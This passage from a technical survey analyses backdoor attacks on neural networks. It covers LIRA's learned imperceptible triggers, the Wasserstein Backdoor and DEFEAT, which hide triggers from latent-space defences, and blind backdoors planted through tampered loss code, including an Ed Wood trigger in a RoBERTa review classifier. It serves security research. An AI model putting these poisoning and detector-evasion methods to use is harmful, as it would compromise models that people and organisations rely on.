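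Work on physical triggers had already used a similar method. If an attacker uses a bandana as the trigger, other people wearing bandanas may activate the backdoor by accident and reveal it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes a remedy called false positive training. The researchers photographed their subjects in five other bandanas, labeled the photographs with the subjects' real names and added them to the training data. Accidental activations became much rarer but did not disappear. The researchers wanted to prevent these accidents, while Nguyen and Tran wanted to defeat defenders who search for the backdoor, but in both cases the added examples teach the model to ignore the wrong trigger.

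Recent work still uses this idea. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) includes both attacks in its main benchmark and generates new near misses for them during training. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, some triggers are split between the picture and the prompt. For these triggers, *BackdoorVLM* also tries adding examples that contain only one half and keep the normal response, to test whether the backdoor would then activate only on the complete trigger.

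Near-miss training can only teach a model to reject the kinds of near miss it includes. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for entirely different triggers that activate the same backdoor. They measured how a real trigger shifts an image's latent representation, then searched for other small changes to the image that shift it in the same direction. They found such triggers for all four attacks they tried, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, and the triggers often still worked after a defender had retrained the model to ignore the original one. The models were trained with plain poisoning, without the cross-trigger or noise mode, and the WaNet backdoors were weak, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those modes would have helped.

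A trigger may not be unique even if no other image's trigger can replace it. Abad and colleagues argue that a network maps many different inputs to similar latent representations, so different changes to an input are bound to reach the same region. Blocking the one known trigger therefore isn't enough to make the model safe, but a defender can find the backdoor without the attacker's exact trigger, since any change that leads to the same region will expose it.

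## How does LIRA learn the trigger and the classifier together?

BadNets and WaNet choose a trigger first and then train a classifier to respond to it. In LIRA (Learnable, Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack), a trigger generator learns to add faint noise to each image while the classifier learns to respond to that noise. Doan and colleagues argue that a hand-made trigger is easier to see and less effective than it could be, because it isn't fitted to the classifier.

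### The optimisation problem

The triggered image is the original plus the generator's noise:

T(x) = x + g(x), where no value in g(x) exceeds ε in either direction

The generator g reads the image x and returns noise of the same dimensions. The limit ε applies separately to every pixel and colour channel, so the generator can change the whole picture slightly but can't change any part of it much. The attacker then looks for the classifier f that minimises

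Σ [ α · L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(T\*(x)), c(y)) ]

The sum runs over all training images. The term weighted by α is the usual loss on the clean image with its true label y, and the term weighted by β is the loss on the triggered image with the attacker's label c(y). T\* is the trigger function that minimises the backdoor loss Σ L(f(T(x)), c(y)) for this particular classifier, within the limit ε. The difficulty is that every change to the classifier changes which trigger is best. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one minimisation sits inside another.

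In an invented example with both weights at 0.5, the classifier gives a clean truck a 0.9 probability of being a truck, for a loss of 0.11. It gives the triggered copy a 0.5 probability of being an airplane, for a loss of 0.69. After weighting, the two losses add 0.40 to the total. The classifier can reduce both losses, but the generator can reduce only the second, by finding noise that pushes this classifier further towards "airplane".

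Doan and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 0.5 in their experiments. A larger α raised clean accuracy sooner and a larger β raised the attack success rate sooner, but the final results were about the same.

Every training image appears in both terms of LIRA's loss, so half of the examples the classifier learns from carry a trigger. In WaNet and the input-aware attack, only about a tenth of the examples have the attacker's label. LIRA's loss also has no counterpart to their cross-trigger and noise modes, so it doesn't penalise a classifier that accepts noise made for a different image. The noise varies from image to image, but it isn't clear that it works only on the image it was made for, because Doan and colleagues report no test of this.

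### Why the two networks can't simply take turns

Alternating one training step for the generator with one for the classifier is the obvious approach, but Doan and colleagues compare it with training generative adversarial networks, which has the same problems. Each generator step changes the examples the classifier learns from, so training can take much longer. Training can also stall if the generator quickly finds noise that works, because the backdoor loss then drops to nearly zero and the classifier makes little progress on clean images. This is more likely when one network is stronger than the other.

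The comparison is only partly apt because LIRA's two networks, like the Backdoor Generating Network and its classifier, are both trained to lower the backdoor loss. Doan and colleagues describe each update of the generator as adding "more difficult" poisoned examples, but the generator's loss favours noise that the classifier can easily recognise. The conflict seems to lie within the classifier, which has to label a truck as a truck and its almost identical triggered copy as an airplane. If its decision boundary moves far enough to class the copy as an airplane, some clean trucks can be misclassified as airplanes too.

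LIRA addresses this problem by slowing the exchange between the generator and the classifier, and later stopping it. In Stage I, which lasts 50 passes through the data, the classifier trains on triggers from a fixed version of the generator. During each pass, a working copy of the generator learns from the classifier's latest state, then replaces the fixed version at the end of the pass. In Stage II, the generator stays frozen, and the classifier continues training on clean and triggered images with the same loss.

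MNIST hardly needs Stage II, because an ordinary classifier reaches full accuracy there in 2 or 3 passes. On the other datasets it takes several hundred, and LIRA's classifiers did not reach normal clean accuracy under the alternating scheme alone. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) give a total of 1,000 passes, which leaves 950 for Stage II.

The two networks therefore learn together for only a twentieth of the training. After that, the classifier trains on triggered images from a fixed generator, much as it would in WaNet. The experiments don't include a classifier trained with a finished generator from the start, so we can't tell how much of LIRA's success comes from the joint stage. That comparison would help show whether the attacker needs to control training, since someone who only supplies data could also use a finished generator.

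### How small is the noise?

In the main experiments, ε is 0.005. Doan and colleagues don't state the range of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε is about 1.3 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. If they are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as in many programs, ε is only about 0.6 of a step. Doan and colleagues describe the noise as between a thousandth and a two-hundredth of the input, which fits the range from 0 to 1, since a two-hundredth of 1 is 0.005. They had to amplify the noise 500 times to make it visible in a figure.

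Such small values are a practical problem because saving a triggered image rounds the noise to the nearest grey level. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, which are multiples of 1/255 when pixels run from 0 to 1 (*L-RED*, 2020). The table shows the effect of rounding, on the same 0-to-1 scale, for a clean image that already consists of whole levels.

| ε | Largest change before saving, in grey levels | Largest change after saving |
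|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 1, but only where the noise is almost at its limit |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 3 |

At 0.005, a coarse version of the trigger would remain. Noise of 0.4 levels rounds to 0, while noise of 0.6 and noise of 1.2 both round to 1. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test on saved images, so it is unclear whether the classifier still responds to this version.

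One result suggests that Doan and colleagues tested on unrounded pixel values in memory. They tried limits from 0.001 to 0.1 and found no significant difference in performance. At 0.001, however, the rounding done when an image is saved would return every pixel to its original value, so no classifier could give the saved image and the clean one different labels. An attacker could still use such a trigger by writing directly to the model's inputs, but not by sending a file.

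Some tiny triggers can survive rounding. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong et al., 2022) describes a trigger that changes less than 1 percent of an image's pixels, each by a magnitude of 1. If that means one grey level, an image file can store the trigger without rounding. LIRA's generator could presumably learn to produce whole-level changes too, but its published loss doesn't require them.

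The trigger's strength also depends on the software implementation. BackdoorBench's version of LIRA keeps the two stages but has separate noise limit settings for training and testing. Its results are comparable with the original's only if both limits match.

### What compression does to the trigger

JPEG and similar formats save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and LIRA's noise is detail of this kind. The closest evidence on whether JPEG weakens the trigger comes from attacks on image-compression networks, which shrink a picture and then reconstruct it. The attacker wants triggered pictures to be reconstructed badly. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) measures reconstruction quality in decibels, where higher numbers mean more faithful reconstructions. With LIRA's kind of trigger, the reconstructions scored about 21.5.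 Applying light JPEG compression (quality 90 out of 100) to the triggered pictures first raised the score to about 30, undoing most of the damage. Reducing the colour depth to 7 bits left the score at about 21.5.

In that experiment, the trigger survived coarser grey levels but not JPEG. The result may not carry over to classifiers, which have a different task, or to noise as weak as in the original LIRA. The earlier *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023) found that LIRA could not plant the same type of backdoor in compression networks set to low image quality. This may be because these networks discard the most detail.

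Studies of classifiers also show that compression can weaken other triggers. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents a training method that helps triggers survive compression. The method worked for a logo and another patch-like trigger, but a random-noise trigger still did poorly when JPEG quality fell below 50. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) compares a new attack designed to account for compression with WaNet and two other invisible attacks, and reports that the older triggers fail once the images are compressed. The comparison did not include LIRA.

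WaNet failed there even though its trigger survived being photographed from a screen, probably because the images were compressed at different sizes. A phone compresses a photograph of several million pixels before it is reduced to 32 pixels square for the classifier, which probably does little to the warp. Compressing the 32-pixel image directly is much harsher.

Nguyen and Tran reported that the input-aware attack also withstood a reduction in colour depth. But its patterns are plainly visible, so this is little evidence that noise of one or two grey levels would survive.

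### Attack results

Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with WaNet on four datasets. Their results, rounded to whole percentages, were as follows.

| Dataset | LIRA, clean accuracy | LIRA, all-to-one success | WaNet, all-to-one success | LIRA, all-to-all success | WaNet, all-to-all success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 93 |
| GTSRB | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
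| Tiny ImageNet | 58 | 100 | 99 | 59 | 58 |

LIRA's 100 percent success rate in the all-to-one attacks is impressive for such faint noise, but its lead over WaNet may be smaller than it looks. Nguyen and Tran reported 99.86 percent for WaNet on MNIST and 99.55 percent on CIFAR-10, which both round to 100. Either the WaNet models in the LIRA experiments were slightly worse, or the table cuts off the decimals instead of rounding. The difference is clearer in the all-to-all attack on MNIST, at about 3 to 4 percentage points.

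On Tiny ImageNet, LIRA's success rate drops from 100 percent in the all-to-one attack to 59 percent in the all-to-all attack. The drop is mostly due to the model's low clean accuracy, which roughly limits all-to-all success, as it did for the input-aware attack. The model correctly classifies only 58 percent of clean images among the 200 classes, so even a trigger that never failed should score about 58 percent.

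Attack success can slightly exceed clean accuracy because the generator also reads the image, so its noise can contain clues about the true class that the classifier then uses. This might explain why LIRA reached 100 percent attack success on GTSRB with a clean accuracy of 99 percent, although rounding alone could produce a difference of this size.

### The human test

Doan and colleagues checked whether people could see the trigger by repeating the test from the WaNet paper, again with 40 people and 50 traffic-sign images, half of which contained the trigger. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

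| Attack | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Blended image | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| Reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |
| LIRA | 60.8 | 40.0 | 50.4 |

With LIRA, people were wrong 50.4 percent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. They accepted 60.8 percent of the triggered images and 60.0 percent of the clean ones as genuine, so they leaned towards answering "genuine" and could not tell the two kinds apart.

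The figures for the other four attacks match those in the WaNet paper to the decimal, so Doan and colleagues appear to have reused them. Different people probably judged LIRA and WaNet, perhaps on different signs and with somewhat different instructions. These differences could explain part of a small gap, but hardly the whole gap between 28.0 and 50.4 percent.

Ordinary screens also show only whole grey levels. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the clean and triggered images can't have differed on screen by more than one level in any colour channel of any pixel, so the result is unsurprising. Because of this rounding, the participants may have seen a slightly different image from the one the classifier received. The test shows that people can't see the trigger, but not that the displayed image would have activated the backdoor.

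### Was LIRA the first attack to learn both parts?

Salem and colleagues and Nguyen and Tran had each trained a trigger generator jointly with the classifier in 2020, before LIRA. This contradicts the LIRA paper's conclusion, where Doan and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, LIRA is the first work to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier. They cite Salem and colleagues only as an example of dynamic triggers, and they do not cite Nguyen and Tran's input-aware paper.

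LIRA combines a trigger computed from the image with a strict limit on how much each pixel can change. The Backdoor Generating Network generates its patches independently of the image, and the input-aware attack puts no strict limit on how visible its patterns may be. LIRA also states the attack as a bilevel problem, which later attackers could extend by adding terms.

### A trace in the latent representation

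LIRA evaded the standard defences its designers tested. Under Neural Cleanse, its models stayed below the detection threshold on all four datasets. (The LIRA paper states the threshold rule backwards but draws the right conclusion.) STRIP and Fine-Pruning also failed. In the appendix, Doan and colleagues computed spectral signatures for 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images from each of three datasets, and the scores of the two groups overlapped.

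Grad-CAM heatmaps of clean and triggered images were almost the same. Doan and colleagues reasoned that such a small change to the image also makes only a minimal difference in the latent representation. This doesn't follow, because the classifier has to turn a change of one grey level into a different label, so its layers must amplify that change somewhere.

Three of the four LIRA researchers soon found that this kind of training leaves a trace in the model's latent representations. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, Doan, Lao and Li (2021) trained a model in much the same way as LIRA and plotted these representations. Images assigned to the same class formed two well-separated clusters, one clean and one triggered. If the target class is airplane, LIRA's loss requires the model to classify a triggered truck as an airplane, but it doesn't require the truck's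 representation to be close to those of real airplanes.

This can be consistent with the earlier result on spectral signatures, because that method compares representations along only one direction. Two clusters that overlap along that direction can be far apart along another.

### The Wasserstein Backdoor

The same paper introduces the Wasserstein Backdoor, which tries to remove the gap between the clusters. The classifier's loss stays the same as in LIRA. The generator now minimises

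Σ L(f(T(x)), c(y)) + D(clean representations, triggered representations)

The first part is the backdoor loss. D measures how far apart two sets of latent representations are. Doan and colleagues take these representations from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, which most defences of this type also examine.

D builds on the Wasserstein distance. If each set is a pile of sand, this distance reflects the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. Unlike many other measures, it gives a sensible result even when the two sets don't overlap. It is hard to compute for vectors with hundreds of values but easy for single numbers, which only need to be sorted within each set and paired in order. If the clean set were 1, 2 and 4 and the triggered set were 2, 5 and 5, the differences within the pairs would be 1, 3 and 1. Their squares average 3.67, and the distance is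 the square root of that, about 1.9.

The sliced Wasserstein distance is a standard shortcut that reduces the hard case to the easy one. It projects all the vectors onto a random line, so each becomes a single number, and computes the distance between the two sets of numbers. It then combines the results from many such lines. Most lines show little of the difference between the two sets, so a reliable estimate usually takes 1,000 to 10,000 lines.

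Doan and colleagues replace the random lines with one line per class. The classifier's final layer has a list of weights for each class, which it uses to turn the latent representation into that class's score. Each list defines a direction, and these are the directions that decide the label:

D = √( (1/K) Σ Wₖ² )

Here K is the number of classes, and Wₖ is the Wasserstein distance along the direction of class k. CIFAR-10 needs only 10 directions, and Tiny ImageNet needs 200. In repeated measurements on samples of 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, this version's estimates varied much less than those from random lines.

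The paper includes a proof that D is a true distance, but this can't be correct in general. A true distance is zero only when the two sets have the same distribution. The latent representations of the CIFAR-10 model have 512 values, and ten directions can't cover a space of that size. If all triggered representations shifted at right angles to those ten directions, D would stay at zero although the sets had moved apart. Training with D therefore directly pushes the generator to hide the trigger only along the directions the classifier uses for its decision.

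The formula also compares all clean images with all triggered ones. That suits an all-to-all attack, in which both groups are spread over all classes. In an all-to-one attack, the triggered images should all end up in one class, so matching the two complete sets would work against the attack. The paper's measurements compare images within a single predicted class, as a defender would.

Training again has two stages. According to the main text, they last 10 and 40 passes on MNIST and 50 and 450 on the other datasets, although the appendix gives different totals. The limit ε is 0.01, twice LIRA's.

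### How well the Wasserstein Backdoor hides

The attack remained about as effective as LIRA. All-to-one success was 99 percent on all four datasets. All-to-all success was 96 percent on MNIST, 94 percent on CIFAR-10, 98 percent on GTSRB and 58 percent on Tiny ImageNet. As before, clean accuracy limited how high all-to-all success could be.

Doan and colleagues measured the trace by computing the normalised Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered images that the model puts in the same class. The column for clean images gives the distance between two random halves of the clean data, as a baseline for normal variation.

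| Dataset and aim | Clean images | WaNet | LIRA | Wasserstein Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-one | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.261 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.125 |

LIRA leaves about as large a trace as WaNet, even though its change to the image is much harder to see. Making the change invisible in the image evidently does not hide the attack inside the model. The Wasserstein Backdoor reduces LIRA's trace by about two thirds in the all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 and by more in the other three cases, but the remaining distances are still three to five times the normal variation.

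These measurements favour the new attack somewhat, because its generator learned to reduce a distance from the same family. A clustering test is more independent. It sorts latent representations into two groups without knowing which images carry the trigger, and the adjusted Rand index measures how well those groups match the true ones, from about 0 for a random split to 1 for a perfect match. Doan and colleagues ran this test on all-to-one attacks with two network designs, DenseNet and VGG. They included Adversarial Embedding, a 2020 attack by Tan and Shokri that had already tried to hide backdoors in the latent representation.

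| Network and dataset | BadNets | Adversarial Embedding | Wasserstein Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 |

Clustering detected BadNets almost perfectly but hardly detected the Wasserstein Backdoor at all. Adversarial Embedding was equally hard to detect in one of the four cases, but its attacks were weaker. They succeeded on 74 to 96 percent of triggered images, compared with more than 99 percent in every case for the Wasserstein Backdoor.

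A low score means that one clustering method failed on the penultimate layer. A defender could examine other layers, or directions that D ignores. The paper also reports that Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Fine-Pruning and spectral signatures did not expose or remove the backdoor, but none of the tested defences was designed for this attack.

### DEFEAT and other latent constraints

*DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a different method to hide the trigger inside the model. The trigger is a single noise pattern that the attacker adds to every image, so there is no generator network. The attacker starts with a clean classifier, attaches small auxiliary classifiers to some of its inner layers, and trains them on clean images only to predict the class from each layer's output. The attacker then alternates for 20 rounds between optimising the noise pattern and fine-tuning the main classifier.

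During fine-tuning, an extra loss penalises any difference between the auxiliary classifiers' outputs for each image with and without the trigger. The main classifier learns to label a triggered truck as an airplane, while its inner layers still represent the image much as they would a truck. The Wasserstein Backdoor instead trains the model to represent the triggered truck like an airplane. DEFEAT can make the inner representations of the two images similar but not identical, because a model whose last inner layer held the same values for both would give them the same label.

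DEFEAT also applies its constraint to the classifier, whereas the Wasserstein Backdoor applies it to the generator. So in Stage II of the Wasserstein Backdoor, once the trigger is fixed, the classifier trains for hundreds of passes with no loss term to stop the clusters from separating again, although the measurements suggest that they mostly stay together.

Zhao and colleagues tested DEFEAT with three network designs on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ten classes of full-size ImageNet pictures. Attack success was at least 98.7 percent in all nine combinations. With the ResNet34 design, clean accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 2 points lower on ImageNet.

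DEFEAT's noise is considerably stronger than LIRA's. DEFEAT's limit applies to the overall size of the change, and on CIFAR-10 it would allow about 4.6 grey levels per value if the noise were spread evenly over the image. Zhao and colleagues report an image quality of 21.3 decibels for CIFAR-10, which by the standard formula corresponds to a typical change of about 22 levels. This may exceed the limit because their method penalises noise above it but does not forbid it. On the larger ImageNet pictures, the typical change is only about 3 levels.

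The latent constraint may also make the backdoor harder to remove. In one repair method, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images and uses it as a teacher for the original. After 20 passes on ImageNet, DEFEAT's success rate had fallen from 99 to 80 percent, while the five other attacks tested were all at 37 percent or lower. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because DEFEAT differs from the others in both its trigger and its loss. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues paired their one-level trigger with training that mixes the latent representations of triggered and clean images.

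## How can an attacker who sees neither the data nor the model plant a backdoor?

Whoever trains a LIRA model can check the results, change the settings and start again. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe an attacker who can do none of this. In this blind attack, the attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, and the victim later runs that code on private data. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov revised the paper in 2021.)

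### What the attacker knows

The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the network designs that people are likely to use for it. The attacker doesn't know the training examples, the step size or the other settings, and can't find out how accurate the finished model is. General knowledge of the data helps the attacker choose a trigger. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that white pixels make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.

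An attacker can hardly poison the data of a company that trains on pictures from its own secure cameras. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about organisations that train on their own premises with their own data. Such an organisation may still use loss code that outsiders wrote. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) cites a user survey in which more than 64 percent of participants on average admitted using outside code without inspecting it.

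Loss code is a convenient target because it is complicated and few people test it thoroughly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the three most popular code collections built on PyTorch, a framework for machine learning. Each contained several loss computations for particular image or language tasks, but the automated tests checked only the shape of the result, not its value. Values are hard to test because they vary with the hardware and random numbers, so manual code review was the only defence.

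The difficulty for the attacker is to write the code in advance, without knowing which model, examples and labels it will handle.

### A second loss during training

For each batch it attacks, the altered code makes triggered copies of the examples and gives them the attacker's labels. It then computes two losses and adds them:

total = w₁ · L(f(x), y) + w₂ · L(f(T(x)), c(y))

As before, T(x) is the triggered version of x and c(y) is the attacker's label. The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is the backdoor loss. The weights w₁ and w₂ are at least 0 and add up to 1.

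Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify every image with a certain patch as a hen. When a batch contains a photograph of a truck, the attacker's code computes the usual loss, stamps the patch on a copy of the photograph, and computes a second loss for the copy with "hen" as the label. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses. The victim's unaltered training program then computes the gradient of this sum and updates the parameters as usual. The attacker's code can compute gradients but can't apply them, so it relies on this update to plant the backdoor.

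A poisoned training set leads to a similar two-part sum, but in this attack the triggered examples exist only in memory during training, so a victim who searched the stored data would find nothing wrong. Retraining on carefully checked data wouldn't help either, because the same code would plant the backdoor again. The code can also add the backdoor loss to every batch, whereas a data supplier usually controls only a small share of the examples. This is why the attack worked despite a defence that limits the influence of unusual examples.

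The functions T and c must work on any data they receive. A fixed patch and a fixed label meet this requirement, as do more complicated rules that compute the attacker's label from the correct one. The total loss can also include a third loss that penalises whatever a particular detector measures. In the published tests, adding it reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Why fixed weights are a problem

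An attacker who controls training can try several pairs of loss weights and keep the best model. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that finding good weights for several tasks typically takes a rule of thumb or a search that uses a lot of computation. A blind attacker can't search, because that would require seeing how accurate the models are.

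Guessing how to weight the two losses is risky because they can differ greatly in size. A classifier that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. The backdoor task may be much easier, since the model only has to connect one patch with one label, so the backdoor loss may soon be close to zero. If the backdoor loss has too little weight, the model may never learn the backdoor. If it has too much, the model may do badly at its main task, and the victim will probably discard it. A balance that suits the start of training may also be wrong later.

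It is less clear how often this matters in practice. When Doan and colleagues varied the two weights in LIRA, the final results hardly changed.

### The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code calculates the weights during training with the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to large neural networks.

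The code first computes a separate gradient for each loss. With g₁ for the gradient of the main loss and g₂ for that of the backdoor loss, it looks for the weights that make this sum as short as possible:

d = w₁ · g₁ + w₂ · g₂

For two losses, Sener and Koltun give a direct formula:

w₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

The dot between two gradients means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, and the double bars mean length. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead. The other weight, w₂, is 1 − w₁.

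Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the main loss and (−1, 1) for the backdoor loss. Lowering the first parameter reduces the main loss but increases the backdoor loss, so the two tasks conflict. Lowering the second parameter reduces the backdoor loss and leaves the main loss unchanged.

Training moves the parameters a small step against the combined gradient d. To a first approximation, each loss falls by the step size times the dot product of its own gradient with d. This dot product is labelled "progress" in the table, and a negative value means the loss rises.

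| Main weight | Backdoor weight | Combined gradient d | Length of d | Progress on main task | Progress on backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

With equal weights, the first parameter doesn't move, so there is no first-order progress on the main task. The formula gives w₁ = 0.6, which leaves a weight of 0.4 for the other task. Progress on each task is then 0.2, so a step size of 0.1 would lower each loss by about 0.02.

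In this example, both losses fall only if the main weight is between one half and two thirds. An attacker who fixed the weights in advance would have to choose a main weight in that range without knowing the gradients, and the range changes as the model learns.

The progress is equal because the shortest sum, if it uses both gradients, lies at a right angle to the difference between them and so has the same dot product with each. More generally, *Multiple Wasserstein Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multi-Objective Distributional Optimization* (2025) explains that MGDA searches for the direction that maximises the smallest decrease across all the losses.

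The shortest sum can also have length zero, for instance when the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In that case, to first order, no small step improves both losses. If the length is not zero, the combined direction improves every task, according to the result by Désidéri that Sener and Koltun use.

### What the algorithm doesn't guarantee

The resulting weights, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call optimal, are optimal only in the sense that MGDA aims for a point where neither loss can fall further without the other rising. There may be many such points, including some where the model performs very well on the main task but poorly on the backdoor. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes MGDA as conservative and notes that it can end at any of these points, with no explicit control over which.

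The guarantee also assumes exact gradients, but training usually estimates them from small batches. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites 2022 work showing that MGDA can fail to converge with such estimates.

Another weakness of the formula is that an easy backdoor could slow down the main task just when the model no longer needs much backdoor training. For example, if the model has almost learned the backdoor, the backdoor gradient might have a length of only 0.1, while the main gradient has a length of 1. If the two are at right angles, the shortest sum gives the backdoor a weight of 0.99. Progress on the main task is then about 0.01, compared with 0.5 under equal weights. The case for using MGDA in this attack therefore has to rest on the experiments.

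### Three triggers on ImageNet

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first tested the attack on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes and is far harder to classify than CIFAR-10. They describe their attacks as the first backdoors demonstrated on the full dataset. They used ResNet18, a common image network, and chose "hen" at random as the target label.

They trained one model from scratch for 90 passes through the data. For the other three, they fine-tuned a ready-made model for 5 passes, as a company might do in a routine update. The table gives percentages, with the figure for the model without the backdoor before each slash and the figure for the backdoored model after it.

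| Training | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | 65.3 / 65.3 | 0 / 99 |
| Fine-tuned | Pattern of nine pixels | 69.1 / 69.1 | 0 / 99 |
| Fine-tuned | Single pixel | 69.1 / 68.9 | 0 / 99 |
| Fine-tuned | Toy figure | 69.1 / 68.7 | 0 / 99 |

The attack succeeded 99 percent of the time with all three triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. A single pixel is about one fifty-thousandth of an image at the size ResNet18 usually receives. The comparison for the fine-tuned models is slightly imprecise because its baseline, 69.1 percent, is the accuracy of the ready-made model before fine-tuning. The table doesn't show how accurate that model would have been after five more passes with code without the attack.

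The physical trigger was a toy Android robot. The attack code couldn't put a real toy into the victim's photographs, so it drew green and yellow rectangles on them instead. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then photographed the toy in a zoo to test whether the real object would activate the backdoor. They don't report how many photographs they took or a separate success rate for them, so the 99 percent may come largely from images with drawn rectangles.

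In the run from scratch, the code stayed inactive until the main loss fell below 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14 for the correct label. On this training schedule, the loss fell that far only after the second reduction in step size, 60 passes into the run, so the last third of training was enough to plant the backdoor.

### Backdoors that change the task

In these ImageNet attacks, every triggered image gets the same label. The attacker can instead assign labels by a rule, so that the trigger switches the model to a different task.

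Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this with a model that reads two-digit numbers, a simplified version of a system that reads amounts on cheques. They made 60,000 images by placing pairs of MNIST digits side by side and trained a small network to choose among 100 labels. One pattern in the lower left corner makes the model add the two digits, and another makes it multiply them. Given a picture of 73, the model outputs 73 without a trigger, 10 with the addition trigger and 21 with the multiplication trigger.

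The attack code can compute these labels from the correct one, so the attacker doesn't need to see the images in advance. The model still has to recognise both digits to give the attacker's answer, much as in an all-to-all attack. It gave that answer for 95.17 percent of images with the addition trigger and 95.47 percent with the multiplication trigger, while clean accuracy was 96 percent. A model without a backdoor scored about 10 percent on the addition task, because a single-digit number such as 07 equals the sum of its digits and its correct label is therefore also the attacker's.

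In another experiment, the main task was to count the faces in a photograph, with the possible answers 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more. Such a model could measure how busy a room is without identifying anyone. When one specific pixel was turned off, the backdoor made the model identify people instead. Four of its outputs then stood for four chosen individuals, and the fifth meant that none of them was present. Someone using this backdoor has to alter the photograph and see the model's answer, which might appear publicly as an attendance count.

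The researchers trained on 22,424 photographs from a collection showing 2,356 people. Each of the four targets appeared in more than 90 photographs, but more than 22,000 of the training images showed none of them. They offset this imbalance by giving the rare labels more weight in the backdoor loss. The model identified the targets with 62 percent accuracy, compared with 4 percent for a model without a backdoor. Accuracy at counting faces fell from 87.3 to 86.9 percent.

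The 62 percent success rate is far below the others, but the task is much harder than detecting a patch, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had chosen a network that wasn't designed to identify faces. The more serious limit is that the attack code needs the identities of the people in the training photographs to compute the backdoor loss. It could read them from information stored with the images or run its own face classifier that already recognises the targets. Either way, the attacker needs much more than general knowledge of the task.

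### Semantic backdoors

All the triggers described so far require someone to change the image or the scene in front of the camera. A semantic backdoor responds to a feature that already occurs in some ordinary inputs, such as a car of a rare colour or a particular name in a text. The attacker doesn't have to change the input when the model is in use, and anyone can activate the backdoor without knowing it exists.

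Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted such a backdoor in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, on 10,000 reviews and tested it on 5,000. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time. During training, the attack code replaced a random part of a review with his name and labeled the result positive.

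Clean accuracy was 91.3 percent with the backdoor and 91.4 percent without it. The backdoored model classified 98 percent of reviews with the name as positive. A model without the backdoor did so for 53 percent, probably because about half of them really were positive. The backdoor raised the share of positive answers by 45 percentage points, whereas in the ImageNet attacks the success rate rose from 0 to 99 percent.

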